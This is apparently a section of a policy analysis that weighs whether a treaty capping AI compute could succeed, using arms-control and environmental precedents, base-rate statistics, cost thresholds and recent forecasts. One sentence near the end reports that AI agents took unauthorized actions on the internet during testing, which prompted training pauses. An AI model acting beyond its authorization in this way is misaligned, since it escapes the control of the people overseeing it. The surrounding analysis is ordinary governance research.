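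| Monitoring of factories | INF Treaty, 1987 | Inspections worked, but the treaty collapsed in 2019 |
| Controls on supplies to outsiders | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Most countries did without the bomb, but India, Pakistan and North Korea built it |
| Inspections on demand | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | No member asked for one in the treaty's first 25 years in force |
| Limits on research | Asilomar, 1975 | Scientists cooperated, and NIH relaxed the rules within a few years |
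| A ban before the technology exists | Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | It has held so far, on a weapon of modest military value |

Scher and colleagues concede that a precedent shows "the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective." The table supports this caution. Governments have accepted each of these measures somewhere, but no earlier treaty combined them all. Several of the precedents lasted a decade or two, while Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades.

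### How the cap would end

In the 1974 pause, scientists knew what condition would end it. Finke looks for a similar condition for ending a hypothetical cap on AI compute signed by NATO members and China, and finds none that is both accurate and easy to verify. An expiry date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research would track the danger better, but countries could keep disagreeing about whether there had been enough.

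Finke therefore recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on these, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A country could also leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken.

This plan would be easier to sign than a halt of several decades, but a country that wanted to resume could reject every condition and wait. Finke also warns that developers who expected the treaty to lapse would use the time to prepare. The nuclear powers did much the same around the 1958 moratorium.

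### Scoring the treaty

The next table compares a treaty like this draft with the five main cases on the predictors of success.

| Predictor | Compared with the five cases |
|---|---|
| Value of what countries give up | Harder than all of them |
| Substitutes | Mixed |
| Number of countries and developers | Easier than the Montreal Protocol, for now |
| A clear line | Easy to state, but its meaning changes every year |
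| Verification | Easier than for biological weapons, harder than for atmospheric tests |
| Enforcement | Easier against small countries than between the United States and China |
| Agreement about the harm | Harder than for ozone or fallout |
| Tolerance for cheating | As low as for biological weapons, if the aim is that nobody ever builds superintelligence |

**Value and substitutes.** The EPA expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the United States a total of $21 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $300 billion on capital projects in 2025 alone, much of it on data centers for AI. Investors are paying for the better models that a cap would forbid, but the spending doesn't measure the cost of a cap, because companies could go on running existing models.

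AI also has growing military value. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships between defense contractors and leading AI companies, and an American program that uses AI to speed up commanders' decisions. Many generals in the 1960s doubted that germ weapons were worth having, but probably fewer doubt the value of AI today.

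Superintelligence might be worthless to a government that couldn't control it, but a government that expected to control it would probably value it above any existing weapon.

The draft treaty leaves developers some substitutes, since they could keep selling today's models and build specialized systems for medicine or self-driving cars. But they would most want to train more capable models with less compute, and the treaty has to prevent that too. Moving nuclear tests underground let the superpowers keep improving their weapons while still reducing fallout, whereas developers who moved from more chips to better algorithms would defeat the purpose of an AI treaty.

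**Who would have to agree.** Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. They form a small community, as molecular biologists did in 1974, but they work for competing companies rather than publicly funded universities. Having few essential parties doesn't guarantee a deal, since the Baruch Plan had only two and still failed.

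**What inspectors could see.** Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. For now, this concentration makes new chips much easier to track than germs, but China is building its own supply chain.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that a data center with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap, so 1,000 would need about 12 days and could perform 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. A cluster that intelligence services might miss could therefore break the cap quickly, but keeping pace with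 an unrestricted industry would take a much larger one.

Under the draft treaty, the United States or China could veto a surprise inspection of its own territory, because the executive council must approve each inspection by consensus and those two countries would be its first members. Scher and colleagues don't discuss this weakness. Any permanent member of the Security Council can block an investigation of biological weapons in the same way. Foreign inspectors might also have less access to military and intelligence sites. This would protect secrets and so make the treaty easier to accept, but those sites are also the best places to hide violations. Each country would have to rely on its own spies to detect what inspectors could not.

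**A limit that weakens every year.** Better algorithms have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued under the treaty, a model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP at the start would need only 10²² after *t* years, where

3ᵗ = 100, so t = log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2

A cluster of 16 H100s, too small to require monitoring, can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. Halving the pace of improvement would postpone this point only to about eight years. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Research would be much harder for governments to police, because a few people with ordinary computers might make an important advance. None of the five historical cases had this problem to the same degree. Nuclear designers got more out of each small test, but no small private group learned to make a hydrogen bomb.

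Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the difficulty. The drafters accept that nobody can recall them, so they would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. But by their own figures, an unmonitored 16-chip cluster could perform that much computation in 73 days. They wrote in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research by much. Models have become far more capable since then, and the more useful they are to researchers, the more closely inspectors would have to watch how people use them as well as how people train new ones.

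AI researchers disagree about how dangerous the technology is. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. Governments also signed the Montreal Protocol on incomplete evidence, but its first version required much less, whereas the draft AI treaty would require its greatest sacrifice at the start.

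Opinion may be shifting toward restriction. By September 2026, both industry and government figures were calling for a pause on the most advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the industry calls do not show that any company would stop before its rivals did.

How much cheating an AI treaty can tolerate depends on its aim. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. That aim puts AI in the same category as biological weapons and heritable genome editing, where a single violation could defeat the purpose of the restriction. A treaty meant to buy time for safety research could still work despite some cheating, as long as the cheaters stayed well behind where the leading developers would have been without the treaty.

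### Do the analogies hold?

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, which a few companies make and which use a great deal of electricity. Governments can control these chips somewhat as they control uranium, which gives advocates of a treaty a good answer to the charge that AI is only software. Baker concludes from a study of nuclear verification that inspectors could reduce the difficulty of verifying an AI treaty to a level handled under past treaties, if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance.

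Advocates also argue that an uncontrollable AI would threaten the cheat as well as the cheat's enemies, whereas a secret stock of germ weapons threatens mainly the enemies. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a shared danger like this makes a deal easier to sustain because it shrinks the prize for cheating. In the earlier invented example of the faster weapon, the prize was worth 50 points and a deal required a 57 percent chance of detection. If the prize were worth only 20 points because the weapon might destroy its owner, the deal would hold even with no chance of detection. Rivals with far less in common than this, including the Soviet Union and the United States, have signed treaties.

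The weak point is that leaders would have to believe in the shared danger. A leader who thinks his own engineers can control superintelligence will still see a prize worth 50 points, and may think his rival does too.

Skeptics reply that AI lacks the features that made nuclear weapons possible to control. Fujimoto and Benz take three differences from an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: private companies rather than governments lead AI development, AI is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. AI is also useful almost everywhere, so a limit would affect hospitals and banks as well as armies. Large profits give companies a reason to lobby against a treaty and look for loopholes in it. As training costs fall, more actors could violate a restriction, and a single violator may be enough to defeat it.

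Fujimoto and Benz add that inspectors have no AI equivalent of the sensor that identified banned missiles under the INF Treaty. This objection is sound for a treaty that restricts what a model can do, but weaker against a compute cap, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without understanding the model.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that critics are wrong to dismiss the comparison over differences between the technologies, since it can still supply concepts such as deterrence, warn of approaches that won't work, and make ambitious proposals thinkable. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't help a forecaster much, because a base rate requires closely similar cases and these uses don't.

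Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argue that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because the plan would have locked in American dominance, and that the superpowers agreed on nonproliferation only once each could destroy the other. Both sides could likewise object that an AI cap favors the other. Scher and colleagues admit that a cap would give up the American lead in AI, but it would also leave the United States with a large stock of chips and existing models.

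The historical analogies seem strongest for restrictions on chips and weakest for restrictions on knowledge. A treaty signed while frontier training still needs huge data centers would resemble the nuclear agreements in some useful ways. The longer governments wait to sign one, the more its verification problems will resemble those of the Biological Weapons Convention.

### AI's own record

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed. The letter listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as work that society had already paused. By then, three gene-edited children had been born in China,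 and the American government had lifted its first pause on gain-of-function research.

No leading developer adopted the pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he didn't commit to waiting. Google announced in May that it was training its next flagship model, Gemini. Elon Musk signed the letter but launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. Still, no company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in the six months after the letter, so judging the pause by releases alone could wrongly classify it as a success.

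In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a nonbinding statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely.

The Sanders and Casar bill is the only one of these initiatives written as law, and it has not passed. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass because Congress had struggled to agree on weaker rules and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Its definition of superintelligence could also cause trouble. The sponsors' summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and some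 people would say that existing models already do.

On November 9, 2026, six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call, promising a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta were not on the list. The signers also promised shutdown mechanisms, but the document sets no common limit on what anyone may build. The French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

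Later that month, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend up to two more years developing rules for weapons that choose and attack targets with little or no human control. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 parties to the convention governing the talks could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

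None of these initiatives currently restricts the development of advanced AI. American controls on chip exports are a restriction, but they are meant to hold back rivals rather than limit AI everywhere. Only the 2023 letter is old enough to count as a failure.

### The closest case for each

| Initiative | Status in early December 2026 | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Proposal that developers ignored | The Berg letter of 1974 |
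| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Proposal | The 2024 call not to create mirror life |
| Sanders and Casar bill, 2026 | Proposal | American cloning bills; if passed, the 1978 ban on CFC spray cans |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Voluntary promises | The Vienna Convention on ozone of 1985 |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | Agreement to keep talking | Cluster munitions |
| Treaty capping compute | Researchers' draft | The Baruch Plan |

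Both letters called for a pause, but they differed in who signed them. The signers of the 1974 Berg letter led their field and gave up the experiments they asked others to stop. Most signers of the 2023 letter did not run a leading AI laboratory, and they asked those who did to stop their main line of work. If the heads of the leading AI companies announced a pause together, it would be much closer to the 1974 case, though far more money would be at stake.

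A national ban on superintelligence would probably work within the country that passed it, as Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors did. The US spray-can ban is a better guide to the worldwide effect. It did not protect the ozone layer by itself, though it may have made the country more willing to support a treaty.

The Vienna Convention also began with cooperation and required no cuts in CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. This precedent gives some hope that the Paris Call will lead to a stronger agreement, but the United States, then the largest CFC producer, signed the Vienna Convention, while the governments of the two leading AI powers did not sign the Paris Call.

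The convention that hosts the talks on autonomous weapons also produced the ban on blinding lasers, but few armies wanted such lasers. Many want autonomous weapons, and the countries that have the technology are the ones reluctant to restrict it, as The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes. In the 2000s, supporters of a ban on cluster munitions gave up on the same forum, which requires consensus, and negotiated a treaty elsewhere without the United States, Russia or China.

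The Baruch Plan is the closest match for a compute treaty because it also combined control of a scarce input, limits on dangerous work, intrusive inspection and a threat of force, and it depended on two rivals, one of which was ahead. The match is imperfect because chips are easier to trace today than uranium was in 1946, the American lead is months rather than years, and the draft keeps each rival's veto, which Baruch wanted to abolish. If negotiators dropped the research limits to make the treaty easier to sign, it would look more like the threshold test ban of 1974, because both countries could stay within the limit while the technology improved beneath it.

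## Turning the record into a probability

To estimate a probability from this history, a forecaster has to decide what counts as success and which cases are comparable. Those decisions affect the estimate far more than the statistical method does.

### The five scores

| Case | Adoption | Compliance | Changed behavior | Aim achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium | Yes | Yes | Yes, briefly | Untested, because the hazard was close to zero |
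| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | No | Probably, to a modest degree | No |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Mostly | Yes, substantially | Largely |
| Nuclear test bans, for fallout | Mostly | Yes, apart from leaks | Yes, substantially | Largely |
| Human cloning bans | Partly | Apparently | Probably a little | Yes so far, mostly for other reasons |

The row for nuclear tests would show much less success if the aim were to slow the arms race. That aim is closer to an AI treaty's, since both concern what people can build rather than the side effects of building it.

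### From a count to a rate

If five out of five restrictions succeeded, the simplest estimate of the success rate is 100 percent, but nobody should be certain that a sixth would succeed. Statisticians avoid this by starting with a prior for the unknown rate, *r*, and updating it with the cases. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, in which the probability density of *r* is proportional to

r^(a − 1) × (1 − r)^(b − 1)

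The chance of seeing *k* successes in *n* independent cases is proportional to r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k). Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, so the result is another Beta distribution, with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *n* − *k* in place of *b*. Its mean is (a + k) / (a + b + n). In effect, the forecaster treats *a* and *b* as the numbers of successes and failures already seen before counting these cases.

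A common choice when little is known is Jeffreys' prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which sets both to one half. The estimate is then

mean = (k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

The next table applies this formula to the five cases under four definitions of success. If the five were a random sample, the true rate would have a 90 percent chance of lying in the interval shown.

| What counts as success | Successes | Mean | 90% interval |
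|---|---|---|---|
| The feared harm stayed rare or is receding, for whatever reason | 5 of 5 | 0.92 | 0.69 to 1.00 |
| The aim was largely achieved, and the restriction deserves much of the credit | 2 of 5 | 0.42 | 0.13 to 0.74 |
| The same, but judging the test bans by the arms race | 1 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.56 |
| The restriction kept a technology that a major government wanted from being developed anywhere | 0 of 5 | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.31 |

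The same history therefore supports a rate of 92 percent or 8 percent, and neither figure involves a mistake in the arithmetic.

Some of the zeros are also misleading. Leaving out the recombinant-DNA pause, which had almost no harm to prevent, changes the count from two of five to two of four and raises the mean to 0.50. The problem is worse in the bottom row, because only the Biological Weapons Convention clearly attempted anything so ambitious. A fair count there is zero of one, which gives a mean of 0.25 and an interval from almost zero to 0.77. The five cases therefore provide almost no evidence about that kind of restriction.

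With so few cases, the choice of prior matters too. Setting *a* and *b* to 1, which treats every rate as equally likely beforehand, raises the estimate for none of five from 0.08 to 0.14.

Even the wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because they account only for random sampling error, and these cases were not chosen at random. Suppose that 30 of 100 restrictions succeeded, and that a success has a 10 percent chance of becoming famous while a failure has a 2 percent chance. On average, 3 successes and 1.4 failures would become famous, so the success rate among famous cases would be about 68 percent. Adding more famous cases would narrow the interval around 68 percent without moving it toward the true rate of 30 percent.

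### The reference-class problem

Every event belongs to many classes, and how often an outcome occurs differs between them. An insurer estimating the chance that a particular man will die this year could use the death rate for fifty-year-old men, for smokers or for marathon runners, and the man may be all three. A treaty limiting AI is likewise an arms-control agreement, a deal between two rivals and a limit on a profitable industry.

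Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem arises under nearly every account of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency, and that probabilities are always relative to some condition. On this view, the probability that an AI treaty will work depends on how the treaty is described.

Better statistics won't remove the reference class problem for a forecaster of AI treaties, who has only one case. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case.

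### Why use a reference class at all?

The main argument for using past cases is that people who reason only from the details of their own plan tend to be too optimistic. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo made this argument in 1993, using an example from Kahneman's career. His team expected to finish writing a curriculum for Israeli schools in 18 to 30 months, but it took eight years. After the members made their estimates, Kahneman asked an expert on the team how similar groups had done. About 40 percent had never finished, and the others had taken at least seven years.

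Kahneman and Lovallo called the team's original method the inside view and the comparison with similar groups the outside view. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a standard procedure. In 2002 he and two colleagues reported that railways in a sample of 258 transport projects had cost an average of 45 percent more than forecast. Someone planning a new railway can look up the spread of past overruns and adjust the budget.

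This works well for railways because there are many of them, they are similar, and everyone agrees on what an overrun is. Restrictions on technology have none of these advantages.

EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people now also use "inside view" and "outside view" for other contrasts. Some use "outside view" to mean extending a trend, deferring to experts or just distrusting any claim that sounds strange. These practices may be sensible, but the evidence for reference-class forecasting doesn't support them.

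In arguments about AI, people often present an analogy they favor as the outside view. A supporter of a pause cites Asilomar, an opponent cites the Baruch Plan, and both say they are just following history. One way to catch this is to ask whether the new case differs from the past cases more than those cases differ from one another. If it does, the argument is an analogy, and the frequency of past outcomes is weak evidence about the new case. An AI treaty might pass this test, but only because past restrictions on germs, refrigerants and embryos differ so much from one another.

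Kahneman suggested choosing several reference classes and thinking harder if their statistics differ, which is what he thought Flyvbjerg would advise (Conversable Economist, *Reference Class Forecasting*, 2023). The statistics differ a great deal for a treaty capping AI compute.

| Reference class | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at arms control | At least partial restraint | 71% |
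| Mostly environmental agreements | A significant role in solving the problem | 35% |
| Bans that one violator can defeat (biological weapons, human cloning, heritable genome editing) | No known violation | 1 of 3 |
| Treaties between Washington and Moscow on missiles and nuclear arsenals | Still in force | 0 of 7 |

Averaging these rates would be a mistake because they measure different things. Part of the disagreement disappears once the forecaster decides what a treaty has to achieve. The seven treaties between Washington and Moscow look fairly encouraging if the aim is only to gain ten years for safety research, since several lasted that long, but they look terrible as precedents for preventing superintelligence permanently.

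The remaining disagreement comes from how hard the cases were. A compute treaty looks harder than a typical environmental agreement on most of the predictors, so 35 percent is probably too high a starting estimate of the chance that such a treaty, once in force, would do much to solve the problem.

### From a proposal to its aim

A proposed restriction has to pass through several stages, and a forecaster can estimate each separately:

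chance of success = P(adoption) × P(compliance, given adoption) × P(aim achieved, given compliance)

As an illustration, if a proposed restriction has a 20 percent chance of being adopted, a 60 percent chance of being kept if adopted, and a 50 percent chance of working if kept, its overall chance of success is 6 percent.

The value for adoption is deliberately low because, according to Scharre and Lamberth, arms control is the exception and states mostly compete in military technology without agreeing on any limits.

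Each probability must be conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded. If Washington and Beijing ever sign a strict AI treaty, they will probably have become much more worried about AI than they are now, and that worry would also make them more likely to comply. The compliance estimate should therefore assume this greater worry. Raising that estimate to 0.9 and the chance that the treaty achieves its aim to 0.7 would double the overall probability, to about 0.13.

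The chain also includes successes that would have happened anyway. Suppose the aim has a 50 percent chance of being met when a restriction is kept, but would have had a 30 percent chance without it. The restriction then adds only 20 percentage points, and the chance that it makes the difference is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 2.4 percent. Human cloning may be a case where the aim would have been met without a restriction.

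A restriction can also achieve its aim despite violations, as the Montreal Protocol largely has, so a full forecast has to add that possibility.

For a restriction already in force, adoption is certain, so the forecaster should drop the adoption link, which leaves 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. This shorter calculation applied to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1976, but the Baruch Plan was still a proposal in 1946 and needed the whole chain. If Congress passed the ban on superintelligence, adoption would be settled for the United States but not for China, so a forecaster would drop the link when assessing the ban within the United States but keep it for the worldwide aim.

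**Easy and hard agreements.** Compliance rates come from agreements that governments were willing to make, and most of those were probably easy. Imagine 100 easy proposals and 100 hard ones. Governments adopt 80 of the easy ones and keep 90 percent of those. They adopt 10 of the hard ones and keep 40 percent.

| | Proposed | Adopted | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 80 | 72 |
| Hard | 100 | 10 | 4 |
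| Total | 200 | 90 | 76 |

A researcher who counted treaties would find that governments keep 84 percent of them (76 of 90), but the true rate for hard treaties is 40 percent. Applying the overall rate to a new, hard proposal would be a proportionally larger error, because 38 percent of all proposals are adopted and kept, but only 4 percent of the hard ones are.

This effect could be weaker in practice. Governments may accept a hard agreement only when they have found unusually good ways to enforce it. If so, hard agreements would hold up better than their difficulty suggests, but too few exist to tell.

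### The risk that would justify a restriction

The inequality for when a restriction is worth its cost, p × e × L > C, can be rearranged to give the lowest probability of catastrophe at which the restriction pays:

p = C / (e × L)

The required probability is inversely proportional to the efficacy e, so halving e doubles it. The table gives the required probability for two ratios of cost to loss.

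| Efficacy (e) | Required probability if C/L = 0.001 | If C/L = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 5% | 50% |

If the catastrophe would kill everyone and a life is worth $10 million, a ratio of 0.001 means the restriction costs $10,000 per person, or about 12 percent of a year's US output per head. A ratio of 0.01 means it costs $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. Someone who expects AI to make people much richer might think even $100,000 is too low.

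Two people can therefore agree that the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent and that a restriction would cost a thousandth of the loss, and still disagree about whether to impose it because they estimate its efficacy differently. The restriction is worth twice its cost if its efficacy is 0.1, but less than half its cost if its efficacy is 0.02.

### Counting partial success

Many restrictions fall between complete success and complete failure. Young puts agreements on ship pollution and on trade in endangered species in this range, and adds that their exact place in it is often hard to determine. Some agreements work for a time and then collapse, as the one protecting North Pacific fur seals did. A forecaster who counts only complete successes will underestimate e.

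Efficacy is the average share of risk removed across all the outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability. For a restriction already in force, the chain above gives the probabilities. The shares of risk removed are invented.

| Outcome | Probability | Share of risk removed | Contribution to e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 0.4 | 10% | 0.04 |
| Kept, but aim missed | 0.3 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Kept, and aim achieved | 0.3 | 90% | 0.27 |
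| All outcomes | 1.0 | | 0.40 |

Partial successes account for about a third of the total. If C/L is 0.001, the required probability of catastrophe is 0.25 percent, compared with 0.37 percent if the forecaster counted only the bottom outcome.

If a broken restriction instead raised the risk by 20 percent because it gave reckless developers the lead, e would fall to 0.28 and the threshold would rise to 0.36 percent.

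For a mere proposal, multiplying by the 0.2 chance of adoption gives an efficacy of only 0.08. It is tempting to put this figure into the formula and conclude that the danger must be five times as large to justify the restriction. But most of the cost also arises only if governments adopt it. If *a* is the chance of adoption, *K* the cost of campaigning and *e* the efficacy once in force, the threshold is

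p = (a × C + K) / (a × e × L)

When K is small, *a* cancels and the threshold returns to 0.25 percent. Poor odds of adoption therefore justify doubting that a campaign deserves much money or effort, but they don't justify voting against the restriction. It is a mistake to cite the 6 percent figure against a bill, unless the bill would impose its costs at home while depending on other countries for its benefit.

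### Efficacy in Jones's model

Jones derived a similar threshold for spending on AI safety. In his model, the first dollar is worth spending only if, approximately,

ξ × T × W > 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a full year's output would eliminate, and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of output. In the baseline case, ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and W is 0.6, so their product is 3 and spending is clearly worthwhile.

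W is proportional to the initial risk and to the share of it that spending can remove, so the condition sets a minimum risk of about 0.33 percent in the baseline case. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk rather than half, the minimum would be about 1.7 percent. The minimum varies inversely with the removable share, as in C / (e × L), but here the relationship is derived from a fuller economic model.

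Efficacy matters even when the danger is much greater. When Jones let the extinction risk range up to 10 percent instead of 2 percent, average optimal spending rose from 8.1 to 20.7 percent of output, but the best amount was still zero in 13 percent of the simulations.

Jones's figures for effectiveness are assumptions. He drew the share of the risk that spending could remove evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so on average it could remove half. Nothing in the treaty record supports an average that high for a restriction that rivals must agree to. Safety spending is also an imperfect comparison for a ban because governments can increase spending gradually, while a ban usually imposes much of its cost at once. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones described a possible future in which international agreements control AI as they do nuclear weapons, but acknowledged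 that AI might be harder to contain because so many people could have access to it.

### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts offer a check on the adoption link. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* reports that 22 people on the forecasting site gave a 16 percent chance that the United States and China would both be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030, and 25 percent by 2035. The forecasts were 19 and 30 percent in an earlier snapshot, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024).

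The same collection has a nearly identical question about whether the two countries will sign such a treaty. A group of 26 put the probability at 26 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2035. The gap between the two questions' forecasts could arise because governments sign some treaties they never ratify, such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, or it could be noise from two small groups.

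The illustrative 0.2 for adoption falls between the two forecasts for being party to a treaty. A treaty that only monitored AI would also count in those forecasts, so the chance of a strict cap on compute must be lower. If a quarter of the possible treaties were that strict (an invented share), the chance of such a cap by 2035 would be about 6 percent. This figure does not account for whether anyone would comply.

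Foreign-policy experts are also doubtful. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal describe a survey of 362 people for the Council on Foreign Relations. Respondents rated how coherent the world's AI rules would be in 2035 on a scale from 0 to 100. More than 80 percent chose a number below 50, and the median was 29. These are scores rather than probabilities, and 84 percent of those who gave a location were in North America. The most common view was that any broad binding agreement would probably start with a deal between the United States and China. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, written before the two countries' leaders met in September 2026, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a chance for cooperation on the worst dangers.

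More than 70 percent of the council's respondents thought that a serious AI accident would make the rules more coherent. A forecaster can build this into the adoption link by estimating it separately with and without such an accident. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the median AI expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and even odds that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. Together these imply roughly a 31 percent chance by 2035. If a treaty had a 50 percent chance of adoption after such an event and 10 percent otherwise (both figures are invented), the overall chance of adoption would be 0.31 × 0.5 + 0.69 × 0.1, or about 22 percent.

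Forecasters think narrower government action is much more likely. The median expert and the median superforecaster on the panel both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order was plainly a restriction, but it did not count because the models had already been released. A forecast about "restrictions" therefore depends heavily on how the term is defined.

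Voluntary pauses have the same ambiguity. In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), 85 forecasters gave a 2.5 percent chance that any of the three companies would announce before 2026 that it was halting all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. In September 2026, Anthropic followed OpenAI in temporarily halting some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, after AI agents took unauthorized actions on the internet during testing (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). By October 10, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave a 40 percent chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month (24/7 Wall St. 2026, *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*).

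On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also asked for rules to block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, but called a complete pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). These episodes are evidence that leading companies will accept short delays to their own work. They are much weaker evidence about a long halt that binds everyone, because each company chose its own terms and could resume whenever it liked.

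### Comparing the threshold with estimates of the risk

The panel's experts also estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. Their median answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances before 2030.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
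| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The restriction with an efficacy of 0.40 and a cost of a thousandth of the loss is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 0.25 percent. The experts' estimate of the risk passes that threshold by 2030 if progress is rapid, but later if progress is slow, in which case it reaches 1 percent by 2050.

But the ratio of 0.001 assumed that the catastrophe would kill everyone. If it killed only a tenth of humanity, and the loss were a tenth as large, the risk would have to be 2.5 percent to justify the same restriction. With rapid progress, the restriction would then be justified by 2050, but with slow progress it would not be justified even by 2100.

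The experts' figures may also be too low for this purpose. The inequality uses the risk without the restriction, but some of the panel's forecasters expected early disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules. Their estimates therefore already allow for some of the restrictions whose value the inequality is meant to measure.
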